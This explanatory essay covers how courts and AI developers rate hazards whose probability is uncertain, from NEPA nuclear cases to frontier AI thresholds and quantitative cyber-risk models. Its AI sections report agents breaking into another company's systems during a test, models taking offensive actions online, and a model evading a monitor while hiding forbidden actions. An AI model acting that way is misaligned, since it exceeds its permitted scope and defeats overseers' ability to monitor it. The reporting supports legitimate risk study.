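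The judges found that enough. The opponents had relied partly on a forecast in the airport's own earlier plan of at most about 114,000 boardings for 2022, a third of the actual number. The judges reasonably took this error as a reason for using newer data, since the old forecast predated the arrival of a new airline. The error might also have made them wary of nine-year forecasts for that airport, but the current standard did not require them to ask how accurate such forecasts usually are. The same court had said in an earlier case that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", and the judges repeated the phrase here.

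### When the probability itself is in dispute

A few disputes have been more directly about probability. The first began in 1976, when New York City's Board of Health banned shipments of spent nuclear fuel through the city (Environmental Law Reporter, 1982). When the Department of Transportation later proposed national routing rules, it remarked that such local bans did not seem to reflect the record of past accidents. Its final rules overrode the city's ban. The department had written only a short environmental assessment, reasoning that the rules would have no significant effect.

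A trial judge found the assessment inadequate, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest of his ruling. In *City of New York v. Department of Transportation* (1983), the Second Circuit reversed him and upheld the rules. The appeals judges thought an agency could discount the harm from an accident by its improbability, so a catastrophe in Manhattan might be an insignificant risk if it was unlikely enough.

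This is close to the multiplication that Kaplan and Garrick objected to. It also relies heavily on the probability, which a good accident record can only partly support.

The Second Circuit had an estimate to work with, but in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it had none. A utility wanted to store spent fuel in casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California, and a local group wanted the environmental review to cover a terrorist attack. The Commission refused, arguing among other things that the analysis would be meaningless because nobody could calculate the probability of an attack, and that the group was really asking for a worst-case analysis, which NEPA no longer required.

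The Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments. The court said the Commission didn't need a numerical probability to study likely methods of attack, weak points in the plant and the releases that might follow, and that it was already doing similar work to protect its plants. The judges also distinguished a range of plausible attacks from the single worst one. The Commission then studied attack scenarios and again found no significant effect.

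In 2009 the Third Circuit reached the opposite result in a dispute over renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey. It reasoned mainly that a terrorist attack would break the reasonably close causal connection that NEPA requires between an agency's decision and the effects it must consider. It added that the Commission had already compared the results of sabotage with those of severe accidents. The two courts therefore disagreed about whether NEPA covers terrorism at all, and the Third Circuit did not need to decide whether an unknown probability excuses an agency from analysing a risk.

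The D.C. Circuit came closest to a general rule in *New York v. NRC* (2012). It held that an agency must weigh the probability of a harm together with its consequences, unless the harm is so remote and speculative that its probability is effectively zero. Almost thirty years after *Baltimore Gas*, the country still had no permanent repository for its reactors' waste, and the government had dropped its plan for one at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission nevertheless found that a repository would be available "when necessary", and that spent fuel could meanwhile stay safely at the plants for 60 years after their licences expired. The court told the Commission to consider what would happen if no repository ever opened. It also faulted the Commission for dismissing fires in the spent fuel pools as very unlikely without examining the damage a fire would do.

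This ruling fits with *City of New York*, because an agency that has looked at both the probability and the harm may still find their product small. The D.C. Circuit did not say how small a probability must be to count as zero, or choose among competing estimates of the chance of a fire. It sent the matter back to the Commission, which wrote a new study, and in 2016 the same court upheld the result.

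### Why comments cannot be averaged

Judges decline to choose between experts, and an official would be mistaken to let the number of comments on each side decide, even if every comment came from a qualified person. If 30 scientists write to warn of a danger and 10 write to deny it, the danger isn't necessarily more likely than not.

People choose whether to write, and those who are worried have more reason to. For example, 200 scientists might know enough to judge a project, with 180 thinking serious harm very unlikely and 20 thinking it likely. If 5% of the first group and 60% of the second send a letter, the agency will receive 9 reassuring letters and 12 alarming ones, even though 90% of the scientists think serious harm very unlikely. A developer who can pay consultants can skew the count in the other direction. The count measures how many people on each side wrote, and a campaign can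 easily raise that number, as the form letters about the council's repeal showed.

Many experts who comment also have a stake in the outcome, which does not make them wrong. The agency's figures may come from an interested party too. In the New Haven case, the passenger projections drew on forecasts from the airline that wanted the longer runway.

The same evidence is also easy to count twice. The Oregon memo rested on one draft study, and the opponents' claims about salmon rested largely on the memo. Ten more letters citing the memo would have added almost no evidence, because they would have shared any error in that study.

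Even two independent and honest experts may answer different questions. The Oregon biologists estimated how many salmon would die if the river warmed by a degree, while the Corps estimated how much the river would warm. Both estimates could have been right, and averaging them would have been meaningless. Other commenters write that an agency "has not shown" that a project is safe, which is a judgment about the evidence and is compatible with almost any probability of harm.

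Finally, most comment letters don't include a probability, so they can't be averaged into an estimate. They are more useful for finding mistakes and gaps, such as an overlooked fault line or a wrong unit, and a single letter can be enough to identify one.

### Making two letters answer the same question

An agency can still get an estimate from the experts who commented. Suppose a mining company wants to build a waste pond uphill from a town with three wells. A state hydrologist writes that the pond is "an unacceptable risk to the town's drinking water", while the company's consultant writes that he expects "no significant contamination". Someone who put the chance of contamination at 3% could honestly make both statements, even though they seem to contradict each other.

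The agency could send both of them this question:

*If the agency approves the pond as designed in the draft EIS, and the mine starts filling it by the end of 2028, will any of the three wells exceed 10 micrograms of arsenic per litre in two consecutive quarterly tests by the state laboratory before 1 January 2049?*

"Significant" now means ten micrograms of arsenic per liter, which is the federal limit for drinking water and was not chosen by either expert. Requiring two tests in a row guards against a laboratory error. The opening conditions prevent the consultant from assuming a better liner than the one in the draft, and the question no longer applies if the mine never opens. Also asking about the same wells without the pond would show how much arsenic the experts expect from other sources.

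Suppose the hydrologist answers 8% and the consultant 1%. The agency can now ask why they differ by a factor of eight. The hydrologist gives a 40% chance that the liner will leak badly and, if it does, a 20% chance that enough arsenic will reach a well. The consultant gives 20% and 5%. They differ by a factor of two about the liner and four about the groundwater, so a test that tracks how water moves under the site would probably be more useful than another report on liners. A formal elicitation adds safeguards, such as training the experts and testing them on questions with known answers.

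If the agency adopts the consultant's 1% and explains why it trusts his model, a court will probably uphold that choice. It would probably uphold the hydrologist's 8% too, because courts let the agency choose between the figures without deciding which is right. Even twenty years of clean wells would do little to show which is right, because both experts thought clean wells were likely.

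## How do AI developers and regulators rate hazards they cannot quantify?

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, rarely publish a probability for the worst harms their models might cause. Instead, they usually choose a few dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons or attack computer networks, and set a capability threshold for each, the level at which the company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. They then test each new model, decide which thresholds it has reached, and give their reasons in a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. The result is a category, such as "High" or "Critical", that determines the safeguards.

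*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes established risk management as a sequence in which an organisation decides how much risk it will accept, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, and compares that estimate with the risk it will accept. A capability threshold lets a developer choose its safeguards without estimating the likelihood of harm.

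### From a test score to a category

OpenAI rates a model as High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It suspects that troubleshooting laboratory work is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it tests models on that. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one test of 322 virology questions, on which 36 experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores, and Astra scored 56%. Astra passed the thresholds on three of the four tests for this level, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

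Where to draw such lines is a matter of convention. Like OpenAI, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a virology test from SecureBio. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, sets the line at the experts' average of 22.1%. A model that scored 25% would be above Anthropic's line but below OpenAI's. Today's models score far above both, so the difference does not affect them.

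Another of OpenAI's tests has 60 questions about practical knowledge that people in the field rarely write down. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% line. But OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and Astra had declined to answer many questions fully. To avoid underestimating the model, OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. This is a sensible precaution, but it added the equivalent of 16 correct answers for questions the model had not properly answered.

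Touzet and colleagues point out that even a perfect test would measure only the source of the danger. Suppose tests showed that a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 5%. If 100 people try each year, the model adds four successful attacks a year on average. If one person tries every ten years, it adds one successful attack every 250 years. The model would get the same test score and the same category in both cases.

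A high score may also overstate what a model can do. Anthropic plans to retire a test in which models design DNA fragments that could get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. It increasingly doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work biologically.

### "Very low" becomes "low"

Anthropic rates in words the hazard of misalignment, which is that a model might act against the intentions of the people responsible for it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as very low, but "not fully negligible". Anthropic later gave its model Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating.

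Anthropic has continued to rate the risk as "very low" while judging it higher than before. In June 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The July rating for Claude Opus 5, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 5*, was also very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. The risk can therefore grow a lot without a change in rating. If each new model raised the risk by 10%, no single release would seem to need a new rating, but ten releases would multiply the risk by about 2.6.

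Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, after its models had taken offensive actions on the real internet during cybersecurity tests. It judged these actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models were still trying to solve the exercises they had been set. Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5.1 card that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but it raised the rating because it had become less certain.

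This is a good reason to raise a rating even if the best estimate stays the same, because a possible flaw can account for most of the average, as it did for plant B. Suppose a developer's best estimate is 1 in 100,000 a year, but it sees a 5% chance that its reasoning is flawed and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. If an incident raises that 5% to 20%, the average rises from about 1 in 17,000 to about 1 in 4,800.

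A reader who sees only the change from "very low" to "low" can't tell how far the average moved, and Anthropic's explanation of the change gives no probability for either term. Anthropic has also used the terms inconsistently. In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it wrote that its assessment "remains that risk is low", but six weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, it wrote that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low risk. Anthropic may have used "low" informally in the June summary, but someone who had read only that summary could easily have thought the August rating was unchanged.

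Outsiders can at least check the reasoning behind a rating. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that claim in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. METR had seen material that Anthropic did not publish, so an ordinary reader could not have done the same check.

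### When a threshold cannot be ruled out

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of cybersecurity capability, High and Critical. A model is High if, for example, it can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies. It is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had already been planning as though each new model could reach High.

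OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It was already dealing with a separate problem from July, when agents running on other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Readers can use OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) to separate most of what followed the break-in from what followed the finding about Astra.

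| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Its agents had compromised another company's systems | Paused many research runs that could execute code or reach the internet; paused some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical for Astra | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules; began monitoring all Astra use that involved tools; planned outside testing |
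| 28 August | No new finding announced | Restarted a large training run after setting new safety requirements |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical | Announced that its safeguards were sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited to a group of testers |
| 3 September | Astra was Critical | Began the release |

OpenAI took the most disruptive steps while it was still unsure. By 18 August it estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and many Astra jobs were still on hold. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of building attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI sought better evidence with a new test built from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected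 browser and take control of an operating system.

In the same announcement as the designation on 1 September, OpenAI declared that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it released the model two days later. It gave no probability for this judgment either. Part of the evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for the previous model. The harm that the remaining 8.5% could cause depends on how often people try to trick the model and how many of those attempts other filters catch.

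Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is a very demanding standard. OpenAI calls its tests a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or longer runs might bring out more. The tests can therefore show that a model has crossed a threshold, but not that it hasn't. Yet OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical in biology, because the model stayed below the threshold on all four tests the company now uses for that level. OpenAI had to accept some doubt, or it would have to treat nearly every strong model as Critical in every category. But without a stated probability, outsiders cannot tell how much doubt is enough to trigger the precaution. The EU court left much the same question open in *Waddenzee*.

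### Below the next threshold

Developers can also make the opposite judgment, that a model is dangerous but has not reached the next level. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

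In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It acknowledged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. It reached the same conclusion in September about the slightly stronger Mythos 5.1, whose card gives the evidence in detail.

Part of this evidence came from experts who used the model to develop attack scenarios and then scored its uplift, which is how much it increases a person's ability to cause harm. The scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. No expert gave the model a 4. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0.

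Anthropic paired five PhD biologists, some of them specialists in plant disease, with people skilled in using AI models, and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the non-specialists', and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

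This result seems to support the view that the model can replace scarce experts. Anthropic accepted that the non-specialists had largely closed the gap in this exercise, but it had other reasons for its verdict. The model rarely produced new ideas, its early plans were too optimistic, and it made errors, some by a factor of ten or more, that mainly experienced users caught. These are good reasons to doubt that it could guide a team through the full development of a new weapon. The exercise also involved only a defence plan on paper, whereas a weapons team would have to make its design work.

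A harder problem is that CB-2 can only be rated crossed or not crossed. Suppose a well-funded team needed four rare specialists last year and, with the model's help, needs only two now. The team's chance of success may have doubled, but the rating would stay "not crossed" because the model hasn't fully replaced the specialists. Anthropic partly allowed for this by restricting access to the model's advanced biology abilities anyway, as it had for Mythos 5.

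Safeguards can fail as well. Anthropic rates the remaining risk for CB-1 as "low, but still not negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report, noted that this rating had also worsened after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic had apparently based the earlier rating on protection that was partly missing.

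### Why doubt accumulates in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by test results, engineering analysis or further claims. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear sites, and they extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

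Anthropic's argument about misalignment has a similar form. It includes the claims that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that the expected harm from the misalignment it already knows about is low. Anthropic checks whether the claims still hold for each new model. Mythos 5.1 was better at hiding forbidden actions in one test, but Anthropic had also started using a stronger model to watch for them. Mythos 5.1 escaped notice in 22% of attempts with its visible reasoning switched off and about 14% with it switched on, compared with 15% for an earlier model under the older monitor. Anthropic concluded that the claim about covert action was not significantly weaker. It also had somewhat weaker evidence for two other claims, because its staff had used the new model for less time, but it did not consider that significant either.

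Small doubts about individual claims can add up. Suppose a safety case needs eight claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If they are related, it could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. A reviewer who approves each claim separately may not notice how uncertain the whole argument is. A false claim removes one of the reasons for expecting safety, but it doesn't mean that a catastrophe will happen.

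An argument can also support a claim with several lines of evidence, any one of which would be enough. If three independent lines each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is less than 1%. But that chance could be close to 20% if all three assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use, because one mistake could undermine them all. Anthropic supports two of its main claims in this way, so the strength of that support depends heavily on how independent the lines are.

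Another weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. The structure of a safety case helps people find its gaps only if they look for them.

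Touzet and colleagues also object that safety cases are not meant to estimate how likely or severe a harm is. A developer may convince itself that a model is "safe enough" without saying how safe that is. They want developers to model the risks first and use the results as evidence in the safety case.

### What the European Union asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with weapons and loss of human control over AI. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework that covers the Code and a California transparency law.

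The Code requires developers to do more than assign a capability category. They must describe how a model could lead to harm and estimate the probability and severity of that harm. But the estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. A semi-quantitative estimate puts numbers on verbal judgments. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which scores threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on a single grid of likelihood and impact. A qualitative estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate", and still satisfy the Code.

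The Code also requires developers to decide in advance which risks they will accept. They normally do this by defining tiers, which must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one level the model has not reached. A developer may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable after adding a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that miss some of the model's abilities, later improvements in those abilities and safeguards that people get around. The developer must also explain what would invalidate its justification.

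This margin addresses uncertainty more directly than anything in the American rule of 1986, which let an agency leave out a catastrophe if it found no credible evidence for one. The margin is easy to apply to a test score, since a developer worried about a score of 31% can act at 25%, but it is much less clear what margin would separate a "low" risk from an unacceptable one. The Code sets no common maximum probability of catastrophe, so each developer proposes and defends its own criteria.

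The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models only since 2 August 2026, so developers have had little time to learn what margin it will consider large enough. The Commission can demand information, order a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Words and numbers

The best argument for verbal ratings is that they avoid false precision. If a company announced that the yearly risk from its AI system was 1 in 40,000, readers might assume that it had accident records or a tested model of the hazard, when it has neither. Verbal ratings also let reviewers who use different methods agree, and the company can change a rating quickly after an incident.

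Reviewers who agree on a word may still disagree about the risk. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Readers have the same trouble, even when the terms are defined. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines each of its probability terms, and "very unlikely" means a chance below 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested how the public in 24 countries understood sentences from the panel's reports. People tended to choose probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they overestimated the chance of events it called unlikely. They did better when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the word.

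AI developers would need finer terms for small chances than the panel's scale provides. Its "very unlikely" covers both 1 in 11 and 1 in a million, and for a catastrophe that difference matters far more than the one between "low" and "very low". Developers could also copy the panel's practice of rating its confidence in the evidence separately from the likelihood. Anthropic could then have reported in August that its confidence had fallen but its best estimate had not changed.

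Verbal ratings are also hard to prove wrong. Even a catastrophe would not show that "very low" had been a mistake, since very unlikely events sometimes happen. A figure of 1 in 40,000 is nearly as hard to disprove, because a single model's record is far too short to test it. But a number lets people compare the risk with other risks and see how far two reviewers differ. A range would also allow this, with less implied precision. If Anthropic had written in February that "very low" meant between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, METR could have answered with a range of its own.

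## Can AI hazards be broken into steps and given a number?

A developer that wanted to replace "very low" with a range would first have to estimate that range. Nuclear engineers list the events that must happen on the way to an accident and estimate the probability of each. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the use of such methods for frontier AI is still limited. One of the more detailed attempts comes from SaferAI, the research organisation where Touzet and several of her co-authors work. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They developed it on cybercrime because AI is already raising the risk there and the losses are easier to count.

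### Four numbers to multiply

The method uses one formula:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each try five times a year to extort money from a company. A group has to get into the company's network (probability 0.5), take control of it (0.4) and steal files worth paying for (0.2). The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, so 500 attempts lead to 20 successes. At $1 million each, the expected harm is $20 million a year.

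Now suppose that an AI model multiplies the probability of each step by 1.5. The three probabilities become 0.75, 0.6 and 0.3, and their product is 0.135. The expected harm rises to $67.5 million, more than triple what it was before. A developer that tests each ability separately could easily miss this increase.

The formula can also be used to estimate how much harm safeguards prevent. If they keep 80 of the 100 groups from using the model, the expected harm falls from $67.5 million a year to 0.8 × $20 million + 0.2 × $67.5 million = $29.5 million, a reduction of $38 million.

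### From a scenario to a simulation

Finding the inputs takes six steps:

1. *Choose scenarios.* The analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. Their lists gave 560 combinations, which they cut down by favouring attacks with a track record and dropping implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets.
2. *Split each scenario into parameters.* These are the four factors in the formula, with the probability of success divided further into the steps of the attack.
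3. *Estimate the baseline.* This is the harm that attackers would cause without useful help from AI, which the analysts estimate from past attacks.
4. *Pick indicators.* For now these are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. *Map the indicators to uplift.* Experts estimate how each parameter would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score.
6. *Combine everything.* A computer draws a value for each parameter from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This is called Monte Carlo simulation.

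In the second step, the analysts have to decide how finely to divide an attack. Small steps are easier for experts to estimate and easier to match with a test. But an expert who estimates a whole attack may allow for routes that nobody wrote down, and the analysts lose that knowledge when they list the routes themselves. If an attacker can try two routes into a network, with independent chances of success of 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44.

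The analysts then have an expert review each baseline. To check whether reviewers examine the numbers, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities they gave one reviewer, after warning him that some might be false. They had raised the probability that attackers could run their software on the victim's machines from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. He also objected to the other two changes. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three numbers, and it shows only that he and the analysts had similar beliefs.

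For the fifth step, the analysts arrange a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and choose about five. They ask the experts to imagine an AI model that reliably solves everything up to a certain task, and estimate how likely a given step of the attack would be. The answers form a curve, so when a new model comes out, anyone can look up its score and read off an estimate. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI would be better evidence, but they are expensive and soon out of date.

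In the invented extortion case, one draw of the simulation might give 130 groups, four attempts per group, step probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.25, and damage of $2 million per successful attempt, for a total of $46.8 million. Thousands of draws from the experts' ranges show how uncertain the total is.

### How errors build up

The extortion case has six inputs, counting the three steps separately. If all six are too high, or all six too low, by a factor of 1.5, the total is off in the same direction by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11. The answer could then be anywhere from under $2 million to almost $230 million, even though no input is off by more than a factor of 1.5.

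If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the total is a factor of about 2.7. But an expert who is pessimistic about one input is often pessimistic about the rest. Murray and colleagues allow for this by taking all the values in each draw from the same expert, so the results include some very high totals from consistent pessimists.

The steps themselves can also be correlated. Suppose that half the companies have weak defences and half have strong ones:

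| Companies | Get in | Take control | Steal files | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defences | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.168 |
| Strong defences | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.085 |

The average for each step is the same as before, but the chance of complete success is 0.085 instead of 0.04, and the expected harm is $42.5 million. The chance is higher because the groups that get past the first step are mostly attacking weak companies, where the later steps are easier too.

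Murray and his colleagues deal with this by asking for the probability of each step given that the attacker has completed the one before. The right answers here would be 0.5, 0.52 and 0.33, which multiply to 0.085. To reach these answers, an expert has to realise that 80% of the groups inside a network are inside a weak one. An expert who overlooks this will underestimate the harm by about half. The method also doesn't yet link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although more people will presumably attempt a crime that works more often.

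Rare, very large losses are harder to handle. Suppose that one successful attack in 1,000 costs $1 billion and the others cost $1 million each. With 20 successes a year, the $1 billion loss happens about once every 50 years, but it doubles the average damage per success to $2 million. Experts who think about a typical attack will probably leave it out. Murray and his colleagues agree that their method probably underestimates the total in such cases, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

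### Nine experts and a language model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Its two benchmarks are Cybench, which has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. A human panel estimated AI's effect for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, because each model needed so many estimates.

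Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates, with a range and a reason for every one. The panel followed the IDEA protocol, a structured way of questioning experts. They made their estimates alone, discussed the results at an online workshop and then revised their answers alone. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-range questions, led the workshop.

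The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't go above 1, while the number of attackers has no set upper limit.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges on questions where they were further from the group's average, since knowing that others disagree is some reason to be less sure. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts' ranges were almost no guide to where they were outliers. This tests consistency rather than calibration, because the whole group could be wrong. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it.

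For the other eight scenarios, the team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which had both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. Some of the human panel's actual estimates of the increase in harm were more than ten times the simulated ones.

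The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the human experts' did, perhaps because they all came from the same language model. The simulated experts sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a more capable AI, which makes little sense when that AI can do everything the weaker one can.

Their narrow ranges caused another problem. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of October 2025 increased the expected harm, but in espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies they reduced it. The simulated experts reasoned that AI might mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower ones, and this lowers an average even when the best guess stays the same. The simulation calculates the average of a quantity as

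(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If the damage from an attack is most likely $2 million but could be between $1 million and $10 million, the average is about $3.2 million. If the top of the range drops to $3 million, the average falls to $2 million. This cuts the expected harm by more than a third, even though nobody has found a reason to think AI makes attackers less effective.

Murray and colleagues warn readers not to base decisions on the exact figures and think comparisons between scenarios are more useful. That is sensible for errors that affect every scenario equally. But shrinking a range has the largest effect where the baseline range was widest, so it could also distort the comparisons.

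### Wider bands

An analyst who distrusts exact figures can use bands instead. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give assessors a workbook for finding hazards, tracing how each could lead to harm and recording their reasons. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the assessors place the likelihood of each scenario in a band that covers whole powers of ten, after considering three questions:

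P(harm) = P(the ability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone does)

If the answers are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01, the result is 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100. An assessor might put this in a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Readers can dispute a numerical band more easily than the word "low", but as with Anthropic's verbal ratings, a risk can grow several times and stay in the same band. A small change can also move a risk into a different band, as it would here if the chance of misuse rose from 0.1 to 0.12.

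The two groups also choose scenarios differently. Wisakanto and colleagues search systematically through an AI model's abilities, knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. Murray and colleagues find that this can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, so they study a few in depth. As a result, they can't add up the estimates from their nine risk models to get a total for cybercrime.

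### Separating the writers from the underwriters

In both approaches, someone still has to think of the scenario. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this a regular job for an agency, which would write a detailed story of a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, who set prices for risks, would then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency would publish the results and write the next story.

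The idea comes from a US government programme for terrorism insurance, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The programme is a precedent for only half of the proposal, because the insurers had to estimate the losses but not the probability of an attack.

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Each story moves one event from the third group to the second. For an imagined event, the expected yearly loss is λ × ξ, where λ is its yearly frequency and ξ the average loss. An analyst who never writes stories might still think of the event with probability π, so on average the analyst's estimate is off by

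(π − 1) × λ × ξ.

If an event happens once in 200 years and costs $10 billion, its expected loss is $50 million a year. An analyst who has a 50% chance of thinking of it will underestimate the expected loss by an average of $25 million a year.

This calculation assumes that the underwriters are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an imagined catastrophe offers no "reality check", and they add a random error to the losses, but they assume that overestimates and underestimates cancel out. People who have just read a vivid story about an event may well overestimate how likely the event is. If the underwriters thought it would happen once in 20 years, they would estimate the loss at $500 million a year, and the analyst who never thought of it would be closer to the true figure.

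Separating the two jobs should help with this, because the underwriters have no story of their own to defend. The level of detail also matters, because a car bomb on one particular corner at 11 on a Tuesday morning has a probability of practically zero. A useful estimate would cover all attacks of roughly that kind, and the underwriters would have to agree on which attacks to include.

### Scenarios that nobody listed

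The agency's estimate leaves out events that nobody has imagined, however many stories the agency writes. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have written many stories may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed.

SaferAI's models make no allowance in two places for events the analysts didn't list. One is within a scenario, where an attacker might find an unlisted route. The usual remedy is to add a "leak" term, a small probability that some other route works, much like Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other". Murray and colleagues accept that this matters but set the term to zero to keep their first models simple.

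The chance of an unlisted route matters more when the target looks safer. For the network with two routes and a 44% chance of a break-in, adding a 1% chance of an unlisted route raises the total to just under 45%. A better-defended network might have two listed routes with chances of 1 in 1,000 each, or about 1 in 500 together. Adding the same 1% chance raises this to about 1 in 83, six times as high. So a model of common ransomware loses little by ignoring unlisted routes, but a model of a catastrophe that looks improbable on every listed route could leave out most of the risk.

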